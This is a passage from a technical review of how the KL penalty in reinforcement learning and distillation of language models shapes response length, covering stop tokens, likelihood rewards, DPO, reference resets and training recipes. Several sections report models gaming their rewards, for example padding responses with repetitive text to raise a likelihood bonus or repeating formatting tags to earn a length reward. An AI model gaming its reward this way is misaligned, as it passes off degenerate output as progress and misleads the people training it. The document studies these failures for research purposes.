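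A stop-token mismatch may also account for part of Zhao and colleagues' result. The forward KL raises the probability of any token to which the teacher gives high probability, even one the student has almost never used. It could therefore train a base student to use the teacher's stop token where the reverse KL could not.

### Inflation that the fixes leave unexplained

Matching the stop tokens did not always prevent responses from running to the length limit. Yang and colleagues also distilled the final version of K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model, into its own earlier checkpoints. The pretrained checkpoint preferred a different stop token from the final model's, but it used the final model's token often enough to learn from it, and it switched to that token during training. Later in the 400-step run, its probabilities for both tokens fell anyway, and almost every response reached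 the length limit. The same thing happened more gradually with a fix that treated the two tokens as a single action. Checkpoints from later in the model's original training, trained for 200 steps, stopped normally with or without the fix.

Yang and colleagues suspect the missing future part of the gradient. They prove that, at any point in the text, leaving it out reduces the upward push on the stop token's score by

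p · C,

where p is the student's stopping probability and C is the average divergence still to come after the next token. Stopping contributes zero to C, because nothing follows it. If the student stops with probability 0.5 and continuing leads to another 10 nats, C is 5 and the missing push is 2.5. If the stopping probability has already fallen to 0.01, C is 9.9 and the missing push is only about 0.1. The future part would therefore do most to prevent a collapse before it starts, and little to reverse it afterwards.

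The proof compares two updates and doesn't show that the usual one makes responses longer. If the teacher favours stopping, the student can still learn to stop when the update omits the future part. Yang and colleagues call the omission a plausible contributor to early length growth and leave the late collapse for future work. A run with the future part restored would directly test whether the omission contributes to the early growth, but all their runs leave it out.

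A different teacher-student pairing also suggests that stop tokens are only part of the problem. *SimpleOPD* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) distilled SU-01, a teacher that can reason for more than 100,000 tokens, into students with a training limit of up to 32,000 tokens. The students' responses grew rapidly and often hit the limit. Removing the reward from the tokens that end the reasoning and the response made training steadier for a while, but the share of cut-off responses later rose sharply again. The closed-form optimum predicts some lengthening here, since matching the teacher means writing responses as long as the teacher's.

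### Rewarding likelihood instead

A related experiment rewarded text to which the reference model assigned high probability. This likelihood reward differs from a KL penalty because it leaves out the policy's own probabilities.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. When they rewarded only the constraints, the average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152, often because the model barely answered the request. They then added a bonus to any response that met at least one constraint:

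bonus = 0.1 · exp(average log-probability per token),

using the frozen starting model's probabilities given the request without its constraints.

The average response grew to 1,677 tokens. The share of distinct pairs among adjacent tokens fell from 0.713 before training to 0.177, which indicates heavy repetition. An AI judge's rating of how well responses answered the request fell from 3.98 to 1.91 out of 10. The loss also included a KL penalty with β = 0.001, which was too weak to prevent these changes.

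The difference between the likelihood bonus and a KL penalty is easiest to see when the policy is repeating text in a loop. If the policy and the reference model both give every repeated token a probability of 0.99, the KL penalty is zero and does nothing to discourage the loop. The likelihood bonus for the same text is 0.099, almost the maximum, so it rewards the policy for repeating itself.

Because the reward averages log-probability over tokens, the model can raise it by adding predictable tokens. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68 during training. As an illustration, if the model had kept a 485-token response unchanged and added 1,192 tokens, the added tokens would have needed an average log-probability of about −0.35, or a typical probability of 0.71, to produce that rise. If the reward had used the sum instead, the same addition would have lowered it by about 413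 nats.

Yoon and colleagues solved the problem by giving a fixed bonus only when the average log-probability fell within a range taken from the starting model's own responses. The average response length was then 550 tokens, and it rose to 780 when they removed the range's upper limit.

### What carries over to ordinary reinforcement learning

Stop-token mismatch should rarely affect an ordinary run, because the reference model is usually a frozen copy of the initial policy, so both models start with the same stop-token probabilities. The mismatch could recur if the reference is a separately trained model.

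Reinforcement learning also has this pressure to stop early, in a weaker form, if the code includes the penalties on later tokens. When every response to a problem earns the same reward, only the penalty distinguishes them, as in distillation. The policy could remove the penalty by returning to the reference, but training on other problems may prevent this. Suppose that training keeps the policy 0.0005 nats per token away from a reference that averages 2,000 tokens, so that h, the reference's stopping probability at each token, is also 0.0005. The best stopping probability is then about 0.001, and the mean length halves to 1,000 tokens.

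A task reward can easily outweigh this pressure, because at β = 0.001 the divergence over 2,000 tokens would lower the reward by only 0.001.

The incentive to loop is also weaker when the policy has a task reward to lose. A response that repeats itself until the length limit often never gives a final answer, so it gets no verifiable reward. Avoiding 20 nats of divergence at β = 0.001 reduces the penalty by 0.02, far less than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. On problems the policy never solves, however, it has no task reward to lose.

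The finding that carries over most directly is that the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's stopping behaviour, which can make responses longer or shorter. He and colleagues added a second KL term to the loss, toward the student's starting model, with a coefficient of 0.5, and the share of cut-off responses fell to nearly zero. The term toward the teacher had made responses longer, and the term toward the starting model limited their length, although neither term penalises length directly.

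The second term can do this without charging earlier choices for later divergence, because it acts wherever the student might stop. With coefficients of 1 for the teacher and 0.5 for the starting model, the best next-token distribution at each point, ignoring later text, is proportional to

teacher^(2/3) · starting model^(1/3).

Suppose that after a complete answer the teacher stops with probability 0.001 and the starting model with probability 0.9. The combined stopping probability is about 0.02. If the same choice kept coming up, the student would pass about 50 such points before stopping, and the teacher about 1,000.

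Luo and colleagues used a similar term and also trained the student on complete reference solutions. With both, the collapse disappeared for one student-teacher pair, while another showed a mild rise in cut-off responses near the end of training. The KL term alone raised average accuracy from 28.0% to 29.7%, and adding the solutions raised it to 35.7%. Those accuracy figures don't show how much each change affected length, so He and colleagues provide the clearer evidence that a KL term in the loss can limit length. But their coefficient of 0.5 is 500 times verl's default of 0.001, and the penalty is weighed against a reward measured in nats instead of a reward for correct answers, so the size of the effect doesn't transfer to a typical GRPO run.

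## Vary the coefficient and watch response length

Raising β under two rewards, one that lengthens responses and one that shortens them, can test whether the KL penalty acts on length or on departure from the reference model. A penalty on every token would shorten responses under both rewards, whereas a pull toward the reference model would move them back toward that model's own response length, shortening the long ones and lengthening the short ones.

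The example of a constant stopping probability gives a sense of scale. Suppose the reference averages 1,000 tokens and the reward either adds or subtracts 0.00002 for each token. The optimal mean lengths are then:

| Setting | Reward adds 0.00002 per token | Reward subtracts 0.00002 per token |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.05 | 1,667 | 714 |
| β = 0.15 | 1,154 | 882 |
| β = 0.05 with an explicit length cost of 0.00001 | 1,250 | 625 |

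Tripling β moves both means toward 1,000, while the explicit length cost lowers both.

### Rewards that favour long responses

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the lengthening half of this test. They trained Llama-7B models with PPO against three reward models, one each for general questions (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They used Hugging Face's TRL library, whose PPO trainer puts the penalty in the reward. They raised β from their standard 0.04 to 0.12, expecting that a policy closer to its starting model would also stay closer to its starting length.

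| Dataset | Mean tokens before training | At β = 0.04 | At β = 0.12 | Reward lost by raising β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 120 | 0.31 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 250 | 0.44 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 97 | 0.30 |

The higher coefficient removed 85% of the added length on WebGPT, 13% on Stack and none on RLCD. It reduced the reward on all three, so it was strong enough to change the training. In simulated human comparisons, the policies trained at β = 0.12 won 43% to 45% of the time against those trained at 0.04.

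The Stack result is hard to interpret because responses could not exceed 256 tokens. Singhal and colleagues note that the Stack model tended to keep writing indefinitely after training. Even if its responses without the limit would have averaged 600 tokens at one coefficient and 400 at the other, both measured averages would be near 256.

The penalty's apparent success on WebGPT is suspicious because the effect is so large. By the earlier approximation, a policy can raise its mean length from 100 tokens to 230 just by stopping less often, with a divergence of about 0.47 nats. At β = 0.12, that lowers the reward by only 0.06, yet the run gave up 0.31 units of reward. Almost all the available reward came from length. Singhal and colleagues compared responses of similar length before and after training at β = 0.04, and found that these improvements accounted for only 2% of the gain.

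One explanation is that the added text also departed from the reference in its wording, which would give long responses a larger KL penalty than the approximation suggests. Another is that the higher coefficient slowed training and the run ended before responses had grown. The runs lasted only 150 to 200 steps, and Singhal and colleagues report that coefficients above 0.12 kept the model from converging. A short run at high β can therefore end near the reference's length before the policy reaches its optimum. The WebGPT figures aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations without the divergence at each coefficient and a longer run.

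On RLCD, the approximation predicts that the KL penalty will do little to restrain length. Going from 59 tokens to 97 requires a divergence of only about 0.15 nats, which reduces the reward by about 0.02 units at β = 0.12. An explicit length penalty, proportional to length and scaled by the spread of rewards in recent batches, brought the mean down to 72 tokens. The reward model's score was 5.20, the same as in the run with the higher KL coefficient, where responses averaged 97 tokens. For the same loss of reward, the length penalty removed about two-thirds of the added length, while the higher KL coefficient removed none. This comparison is available only for RLCD because the length penalty stopped the model from learning on the other two datasets.

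### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scores only length,

reward = 1 − | T/L − 1 |,

where T is the number of tokens and L a target. They trained with β = 0.04 and with no penalty. For comparison, they drew eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest.

| Dataset | Before training | Target | With the penalty | Without the penalty | Longest of eight |
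|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 156 | 118 | 167 | 141 |
| Stack | 203 | 250 | 252 | 248 | 249 |
| RLCD | 59 | 120 | 98 | 163 | 117 |

The penalty held back length on WebGPT and RLCD. On Stack, both runs ended at the target, which was just below the cap.

The last column shows that responses can get much longer with only a small divergence. The best-of-n bound limits the divergence from keeping the longest of eight responses to about 1.2 nats, yet this nearly doubles the mean length on RLCD and adds 41% on WebGPT. At β = 0.04, the penalty is at most 0.05 units of reward. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the penalty stopped at 118 tokens, 23 short of the longest-of-eight average. Under the formula, those 23 tokens would add up to 0.15 to the reward, three times the 0.05 limit on the penalty. This again suggests that training ended before the policy reached the best trade-off, even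 at the lower coefficient.

The RLCD run without a KL penalty overshot its target by 43 tokens, although the formula reduces the reward for every token beyond 120. Responses were capped at 156 tokens in training and 256 in evaluation, so some of the overshoot could appear only in evaluation. The 65-token difference between the runs with and without the KL penalty may therefore overstate how much the penalty limited length during training.

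Not every reward makes responses longer. When Singhal and colleagues trained against a harmlessness reward model that scored longer responses slightly lower, response length did not increase.

Practitioners often change the KL coefficient and a length penalty together, which hides the contribution of each. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company's GRPO training with a reward model that favoured wordy answers. The recipe raised the KL coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01 and also multiplied the reward by a factor that fell when a response was much longer than a larger model's answer to the same prompt. Mean response lengths were 1,220 tokens on one test and 320 on another, compared with 2,010 and 375 for the alternative. The company raised β to limit drift rather than length, because at the lower value quality stopped improving while the reward kept rising.

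### Direct preference optimization needed a separate length term

The loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the same KL-penalised objective as RLHF. DPO's implicit reward for an answer is β times the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. Training makes this reward higher for the preferred answer in each pair than for the other.

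DPO can make answers much longer, although it should limit length somewhat if the KL penalty does. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. The trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, even though preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries). Singhal and colleagues also saw answers grow with DPO, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD.

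Park and colleagues tried β at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and smaller values gave longer answers. Both readings predict this when the preferences favour length. To control length directly, they subtracted α for each token in the objective, which is the explicit length cost under another name. The quantity that DPO raises for each pair then becomes

β · (log-ratio of preferred − log-ratio of rejected) + α · (length of preferred − length of rejected).

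Suppose α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 20 tokens longer. The length term already adds 0.2 to the gap between the answers, so the policy doesn't have to change as much. If the preferred answer is 20 tokens shorter, the term subtracts 0.2 and the policy must change more. Training therefore changes the policy less when length might explain the preference and more when the shorter answer is preferred.

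With this length term, answers stayed much closer to the starting model's length. Runs with the term at β = 0.05 produced answers about as long as ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, but diverged significantly more from the reference. They also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, by close to 20 percentage points on dialogue and 15 on summaries. Policies with similar mean lengths can therefore have very different divergences. Across all their runs, Park and colleagues found only a weak correlation between length and divergence.

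This evidence is limited because DPO, unlike PPO, trains on a fixed set of answers and never computes a penalty on the policy's own responses. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the trained model's own answers. The growth in length may have come largely from responses unlike any in the dataset. PPO measures its penalty on fresh samples, so it could restrain such responses better.

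### Rewards that favour short responses

Most work on verifiable rewards compares runs with and without the KL penalty, but those rewards don't inherently favor short responses. Two 2026 studies used other rewards that shortened the reasoning, and both varied the KL coefficient.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a model's reasoning by the log-probability that the model then gave to a known correct answer. They trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on long mathematical proofs and on general instructions, without a KL penalty in the main runs. The reasoning nearly disappeared:

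| Model and data | Reasoning tokens before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 474 | 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 226 | 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 134 | 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 84 | 17 |

About five of the remaining tokens were formatting. To find the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the untrained model to generate 1,000 pieces of reasoning for each of 100 problems. For a given problem, the correct answer tended to have a lower log-probability when the reasoning was longer, so shorter reasoning tended to earn a higher reward from the start.

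They then added the KL penalty and raised its coefficient. This prevented the sharp fall in length, as did a separate penalty for reasoning shorter than a set minimum. If the KL penalty had acted as an additional cost on tokens, it would have sped up the shortening, so the result fits a pull toward the reference. But the log-probability of the correct answer fell as either penalty grew stronger, so maintaining the length did not preserve the benefit of reasoning.

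These runs applied the penalty in the loss, whereas Singhal and colleagues applied it in the reward. The result therefore confirms that the penalty affects when the model stops, but it doesn't show what a summed penalty in the reward would do.

Shortening responses could raise or lower the summed KL penalty. With a constant stopping probability, cutting the mean from 474 tokens to 10 adds about 2.9 nats. If the policy also diverged by 0.01 nats at every token for other reasons, dropping 464 tokens would remove 4.6 nats, so the cut would lower the penalty overall. At 0.001 nats per token, the reduction would be under 0.5 nats, and the cut would raise the penalty.

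### Certainty rewards for code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for being certain, without checking whether its programs worked. They tried four measures of certainty, each averaged over the response: how far the next-token distributions were from uniform (self-certainty), how low their entropy was, how probable the chosen tokens were, and the gap between the most likely token and the second. Responses began at about 7,300 tokens, with a cap of 8,192. Without a KL penalty, all four rewards shortened responses to between 731 and 1,049 tokens by step 100. Responses in a run rewarded for passing tests were still about 5,300 tokens long.

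They repeated the runs with β = 0.005. The final lengths were:

| Reward | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 607 (step 200) | 1,460 (step 80) |
| Low entropy | about 8,100 (step 160) | 1,038 |
| Probability of chosen tokens | about 8,000 (step 170) | 1,170 |
| Lead over the second token | about 8,180 (step 150) | 1,170 |

The self-certainty row compares the two runs at different steps, but a fairer comparison is possible because responses in the run without the penalty had already fallen below 1,000 tokens by step 90. At a similar stage, the penalised run's responses were roughly 50% longer, though they had still lost 80% of their starting length. On a 7-billion-parameter code model with the same reward, the penalised run kept longer responses throughout training. Both results support the view that the penalty pulls the model toward the reference, and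 show that a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the shortening without stopping it.

In the other three rows, the penalised runs ended with short responses and the unpenalised runs ended near the cap, which seems to support the length reading. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevented a collapse into maximum-length responses. But the unpenalised responses were also short at step 100, close to the penalised runs' final lengths of 1,038 to 1,170 tokens, so they must have shrunk before they grew. If the penalised runs ended around step 100, as the self-certainty run did, they may have stopped before their responses grew. Comparing lengths at equal steps would settle this, as would a penalised run of 170 steps.

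The extra length also did not improve accuracy, which suggests it was not useful reasoning. When the reward was based on the chosen tokens, the penalised run solved 14.2% of problems with 1,170 tokens, while the unpenalised run solved 13.9% with about 8,000. Token choices in the longer responses had become nearly deterministic, with almost no entropy left.

### A length penalty crossed with a KL penalty

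The cleanest separation of the KL penalty from the length penalty comes from an experiment with very short responses. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Most descriptions allowed two correct phrasings that differed by one token, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The reward was 1 for a correct sentence, minus a penalty for length. They tested every combination of four length penalties (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 per token) and two KL coefficients (0 and 0.04) with three random seeds each, for 24 runs.

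With a length penalty of c per token and a KL coefficient of β, the closed-form optimal policy's odds of choosing a phrasing that is Δ tokens shorter are exp(cΔ/β) times the reference model's odds. Without a length penalty, the odds are the same as the reference model's.

The runs used GRPO with k3 in the loss and no division by the group's standard deviation, so the balance point for k3 applies instead of the exact formula. If the reference chose each phrasing half the time, the expected shares of the short one at β = 0.04 would be:

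| Length cost per token | Exact penalty | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 84% |

With the KL penalty, the preference for short phrasings rose gradually as the length penalty increased. Without the KL penalty, even the smallest length penalty pushed the share of short phrasings above 98% in both trained constructions with an optional "that". The KL penalty therefore kept some longer phrasings in use even though the reward favoured shorter ones. The direction of this effect is what we would expect from a pull toward the reference, but not from a penalty on tokens.

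With neither a length cost nor a KL penalty, the share of short phrasings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the seed. Both phrasings earned the same reward, so the objective favored neither, and small random differences early in training could decide between them. A single run without a KL penalty can therefore drift toward longer or shorter text by chance. Singhal et al. and Jin et al. report one length for each setting and no spread across seeds, so differences as small as the 3 tokens on RLCD are not evidence of an effect.

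The differences in this experiment were one or two tokens, and no response could exceed 64. Divergence has little room to build up over such short responses, and the penalty was also in the loss. Clark and colleagues isolated the two costs at a single choice of wording, but their result doesn't establish how a summed penalty affects a response of 10,000 tokens.

### Run both halves on one model

None of these studies varies the coefficient of a summed KL penalty in the reward while rewarding longer responses in some runs and shorter ones in others on the same model. A team with a working training recipe could do this with a small change, keeping the usual task reward but adding a fixed amount per token in one set of runs and subtracting the same amount in another. The task reward is needed because training for length alone would put little pressure on the policy to change its wording, so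 extra tokens would add almost no divergence.

The per-token reward or penalty should be small enough for the KL penalty to matter. For a reference model that averages 1,000 tokens, a reasonable size based on the constant-stopping example is about 0.000025 per token at β = 0.05. Adding that amount to the reward would raise the mean length to about 2,000 tokens, and subtracting it would lower the mean to about 667. A cap of 8,000 tokens would leave room for growth. Each set of runs needs at least two coefficients and three seeds, and should continue until both length and reward level off. Otherwise a high coefficient could appear to restrain length only because it slowed training.

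If raising β brings the two mean response lengths together near the reference model's, the pull toward the reference is the stronger effect. If both means fall, the divergence on ordinary tokens is large enough for the summed penalty to favor shorter responses. The task reward can also change length, so a third set of runs with no per-token amount would show where the two means should meet.

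## Decide whether to keep, shrink, reset or remove the penalty

Most teams pick a coefficient without running such an experiment. Since early 2025, teams training on verifiable rewards have removed the penalty, made it very small, updated the reference model during training, or kept the penalty only for certain stages or kinds of text. They justify these choices mainly by accuracy, stability and memory use. Few mention length, though each choice changes how strongly training keeps responses near their original length.

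### Reasons for removing it

The most common argument for removing the penalty is that it has lost its original purpose, which was to keep the model near text that a learned reward model can score reliably. A rule that compares a final answer with the correct one works equally well on unfamiliar text. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give this reason for setting β to zero in Dr. GRPO in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

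The argument is weaker when the rule checks something other than the answer. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a model sometimes satisfied the format rule with an empty reasoning section. The researchers then added a reward for length, and some responses earned it by repeating the formatting tags without useful reasoning.

*DAPO* (2025) argues instead that a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point, so a term that holds it there is unnecessary. In principle, a large improvement needs little divergence. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a policy that always solves it can have a divergence as low as 13.8 nats, a penalty of 0.014 units of reward at β = 0.001. Real runs can drift much further than this minimum, because training also changes wording that has little to do with correctness.

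Liu and colleagues add that the reference model takes up memory and computing time. At 16 bits per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model occupies 64 gigabytes, and it has to process every token the policy generates. The usual estimate is two operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it, so the reference model adds about a third to the training step's computation.

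Several recipes without the penalty have worked well. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models using PPO with no KL term in the reward or the loss. Training was stable, and their 32-billion-parameter model used a tenth of the training steps of DeepSeek's run from the same base model and scored slightly higher on AIME 2024. The scores were 48.1% and 47.0%, according to a survey of replication attempts, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The two runs used different algorithms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

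DAPO reached 50% on the same test from the same base model, up from 30% for plain GRPO. Its breakdown of the improvement lists five other changes and does not include removing the KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, followed DAPO in leaving the term out. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xiaomi's MiMo and SRPO, a recipe for mathematics and code, did the same.

DAPO still limits length, but it does so directly, through a penalty that applies only near the cap of 20,480 tokens. Responses of up to 16,384 tokens lose no reward. Beyond that, the penalty grows by about 0.00024 per token and reaches 1 at the cap.

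### The Skywork-OR1 comparison

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) provides the clearest evidence that even a small penalty can hold back training. The team trained reasoning models in stages, raising the cap on response length at each stage. They compared β = 0.001 with β = 0, using k3 in the loss, on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference model, and the divergence fell quickly toward zero. Accuracy on AIME 2024 then stopped improving. The team trained all its released models without the penalty.

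This is a surprisingly large effect for a coefficient at which 20 nats of divergence cost no more than two percentage points of accuracy.

One possible explanation is that the improvement consisted of many small changes, each worth less than its KL penalty. In the Qwen Pilot Team's token-swapping experiment, changing about 280 tokens per response raised accuracy by 36 percentage points, an average reward of 0.0013 per change. Raising one token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 1.76 nats of KL divergence, which lowers the reward by 0.0018 at β = 0.001. That experiment used a different model, and the real gains are unlikely to be spread evenly, but the two amounts are close enough for a β of 0.001 to matter.

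GRPO can also give the penalty more influence than its coefficient suggests. When every response in a group is correct, or every one is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, but a KL term in the loss still acts on every token. Zhang and colleagues report that both DAPO and Skywork-OR1 discard such groups, partly for this reason. These groups therefore can't fully explain Skywork's result, but they could cause the same problem in a recipe that keeps them.

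A KL penalty wouldn't necessarily have shortened Skywork's responses. In a related run without the penalty, the first stage, with an 8,000-token cap, reduced the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, measured with a 32,000-token limit. A penalty toward the original checkpoint would have pulled those responses back toward 12,500 tokens.

### Very small coefficients

Removing the penalty can make training fail. In the visual-spatial experiments, runs without it collapsed easily, while a coefficient of only 0.0001 prevented the collapse. At that value, 100 nats of divergence lower the reward by only 0.01, so the penalty could hardly have outweighed the reward for a correct answer. It may have helped by acting on tokens where the reward gave no consistent direction, such as those in groups where every response got the same reward.

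*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to keep the KL coefficient just above zero. In its model of training, the policy first chooses a strategy and then produces an answer. Without the KL term, the policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. With a vanishingly small coefficient, the closed-form optimum preserves the relative odds of equally successful strategies.

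Suppose two methods always solve a problem, and the starting model uses a 500-token method three times as often as a 2,000-token one. With a very small penalty, the optimal policy keeps that ratio and averages 875 tokens. The theory predicts that without a penalty, the policy will use only the shorter method and the mean will fall to 500. If the longer method had been more common at the start, the mean would have risen instead. Real training is noisier than this theory assumes. In Clark and colleagues' runs, the preferred phrasing varied with the random seed.

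A larger KL coefficient doesn't always make training more stable. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compared GRPO runs at β = 0.001 and β = 0.04. The run at 0.001 scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four groups of tests and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. At β = 0.04, responses suddenly became much longer for about 200 training steps, often with nonsensical text, and then returned to normal. With only one run at each value, it's unclear whether the coefficient caused this, but a coefficient 40 times as large didn't prevent it.

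### What a reset does to length

A reference reset replaces the frozen reference model with a copy of the current policy, which returns the divergence to zero. The policy can then keep whatever response length it has learned without a KL penalty.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that learned from rule-based rewards alone, with a small KL coefficient in the loss (β = 0.001) and replaced the reference model every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run. It used the same coefficient and interval in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the policy can move far from its first reference over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek updated the reference regularly to balance exploration against stability.

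Near the end of the run, at step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the cap on response length, and responses became much longer. If the resets fell on multiples of 400, the next one came at step 8,400. That reset would have made the reference a model that had already trained for 200 steps under the new cap.

Resetting the reference can greatly loosen the penalty. In the constant-stopping example, a policy that doubles its mean length five times, from 1,000 tokens to 32,000, ends up with a divergence of about 27.5 nats from the original reference. If the reference is reset after each doubling, the divergence from the current reference never exceeds 0.31 nats.

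Resets matter most when the reward itself favours length. Take the earlier example of a reward that adds 0.00002 per token at β = 0.05, with a first reference that averages 1,000 tokens. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, the mean lengths are:

| Training period | With a fixed reference | With a reset after each period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,667 | 1,667 |
| 2 | 1,667 | 5,000 |
| 3 | 1,667 | At the length cap |

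With a fixed reference, response length settles at one value, while each reset lets the same reward push it further. If the reward depends only on correctness, further resets hardly change the optimal length once the policy is almost always correct. Resets can also preserve shortening. If responses have fallen from 8,000 to 4,000 tokens by the time of a reset, the penalty will then discourage a return to 8,000.

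The general rule follows from the closed form. After one period, the optimal policy is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). Using that policy as the next reference multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, so after i periods it is proportional to

ρ · exp(i · r/β).

This is the optimum for the original reference with a coefficient of β/i, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also derives. For R1-Zero's 26 periods, the equivalent coefficient would be about 0.00004, but 400 steps are probably too few to reach the optimum in each period.

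Resets were originally proposed to stop the KL term from dominating the reward. The gradient-regularization study found that lowering the KL coefficient, which also reduces the term's influence, did not match the results of resets. It concludes that resets also steer training toward solutions with smaller gradients. Because resets need many more training steps, the study proposes regularizing the gradient directly.

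Resets became common in long training runs of small reasoning models. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists four recipes for 1.5-billion-parameter models that used them in 2025: STILL-3, two versions of ProRL, and BroRL, which continued training from ProRL. JustRL's own recipe used neither a KL loss nor resets. Training was steady for 4,380 steps, and the model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests with about half the computation of the second version of ProRL, which averaged 53.1%. The recipes differ in many other ways, but resets are evidently not essential for a long run at this size.

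According to Zhang and colleagues, an early 2025 training recipe for Kimi, Moonshot AI's model family, in effect reset the reference at every update. Its KL term compared the policy with the version from just before that update, so the term did not hold length near any fixed value.

A reset also removes some of the protection the original reference provided. If the policy has begun to repeat itself or exploit the reward, the penalty will no longer discourage that behaviour. Teams should therefore check a sample of the policy's responses before each reset.

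### Reasons for keeping it

Stability is the best-supported reason to keep the penalty. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained base models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters directly by reinforcement learning, using one program to generate responses and another to compute gradients. Small rounding differences between the programs gave the same token slightly different probabilities. When the 104-billion-parameter model was trained without a KL penalty, this gap grew until the policy became nearly deterministic and the reward crashed. With the penalty, the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily.

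Tang and colleagues used the penalty only in the first stage, with k3 in the loss and β = 0.0001, and reset the reference model every 400 steps. The cap on response length rose from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000 over that stage, doubling every 800 steps, so they reset the reference about twice at each cap. They then fine-tuned the base model on short, correct responses from the trained policy and removed the penalty for the remaining stages. They reasoned that the new starting point was already strong and that the penalty would restrict exploration.

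They instead controlled length through how they combined the token losses. In the first stage, they summed the loss over tokens, which gave long correct responses more weight. In the second, they divided each response's loss by its length because they expected summing to make responses grow without limit. They removed the penalty at the same point, so the change in length between the stages can't show the effect of removing it.

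Training on mathematics can also damage a model's other abilities, a problem known as forgetting. *RL's Razor*, a study Lambert cites in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The study measured forward KL, which k3 in the loss also reduces at each token, so GRPO's penalty should help limit the drift that predicts forgetting. But the study also found that reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples already tends to find solutions close to the original model, and a correlation between drift and forgetting doesn't show how much an added penalty would help.

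The reward-hacking argument for keeping the penalty is strongest when part of the reward comes from a learned model. Even then, a small coefficient may not be enough to prevent it. In R1's second reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek kept most of the earlier settings, including a KL penalty, and added reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

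Some recipes with verifiable rewards kept the penalty, and their models still improved substantially. Zhang and colleagues list Light-R1, a mathematics recipe, and Logic-RL, which trained on logic puzzles, as examples. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which trained a range of open base models, also includes the penalty in its loss. These results show that models can perform well with the penalty, but not that the penalty helped.

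A recipe can also apply the penalty to only part of the text. *ReMem* (2026) trains a recommendation agent that writes summaries to its memory before answering. Only the answers receive a direct reward, so *ReMem* applies a KL penalty with β = 0.04 to the memory tokens, averaged over the length of each memory, and none to the answer tokens. The penalty therefore pulls only the summaries toward the reference model's usual stopping point.

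### Recipes and practice in late 2026

The table gives the settings for recipes with verifiable rewards.

| Recipe | Date | Coefficient | Placement | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero and first stage of R1 | 2025 | 0.001 | Loss | Every 400 steps |
| *DAPO* | March 2025 | 0 | None | None |
| Dr. GRPO, from Liu and colleagues | March 2025 | 0 | None | None |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero, from Hu and colleagues | March 2025 | 0 | None | None |
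| Skywork-OR1, from the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | May 2025 | 0 | None | None |
| *UloRL* | July 2025 | 0 | None | None |
| JustRL, from He and colleagues | November 2025 | 0 | None | None |
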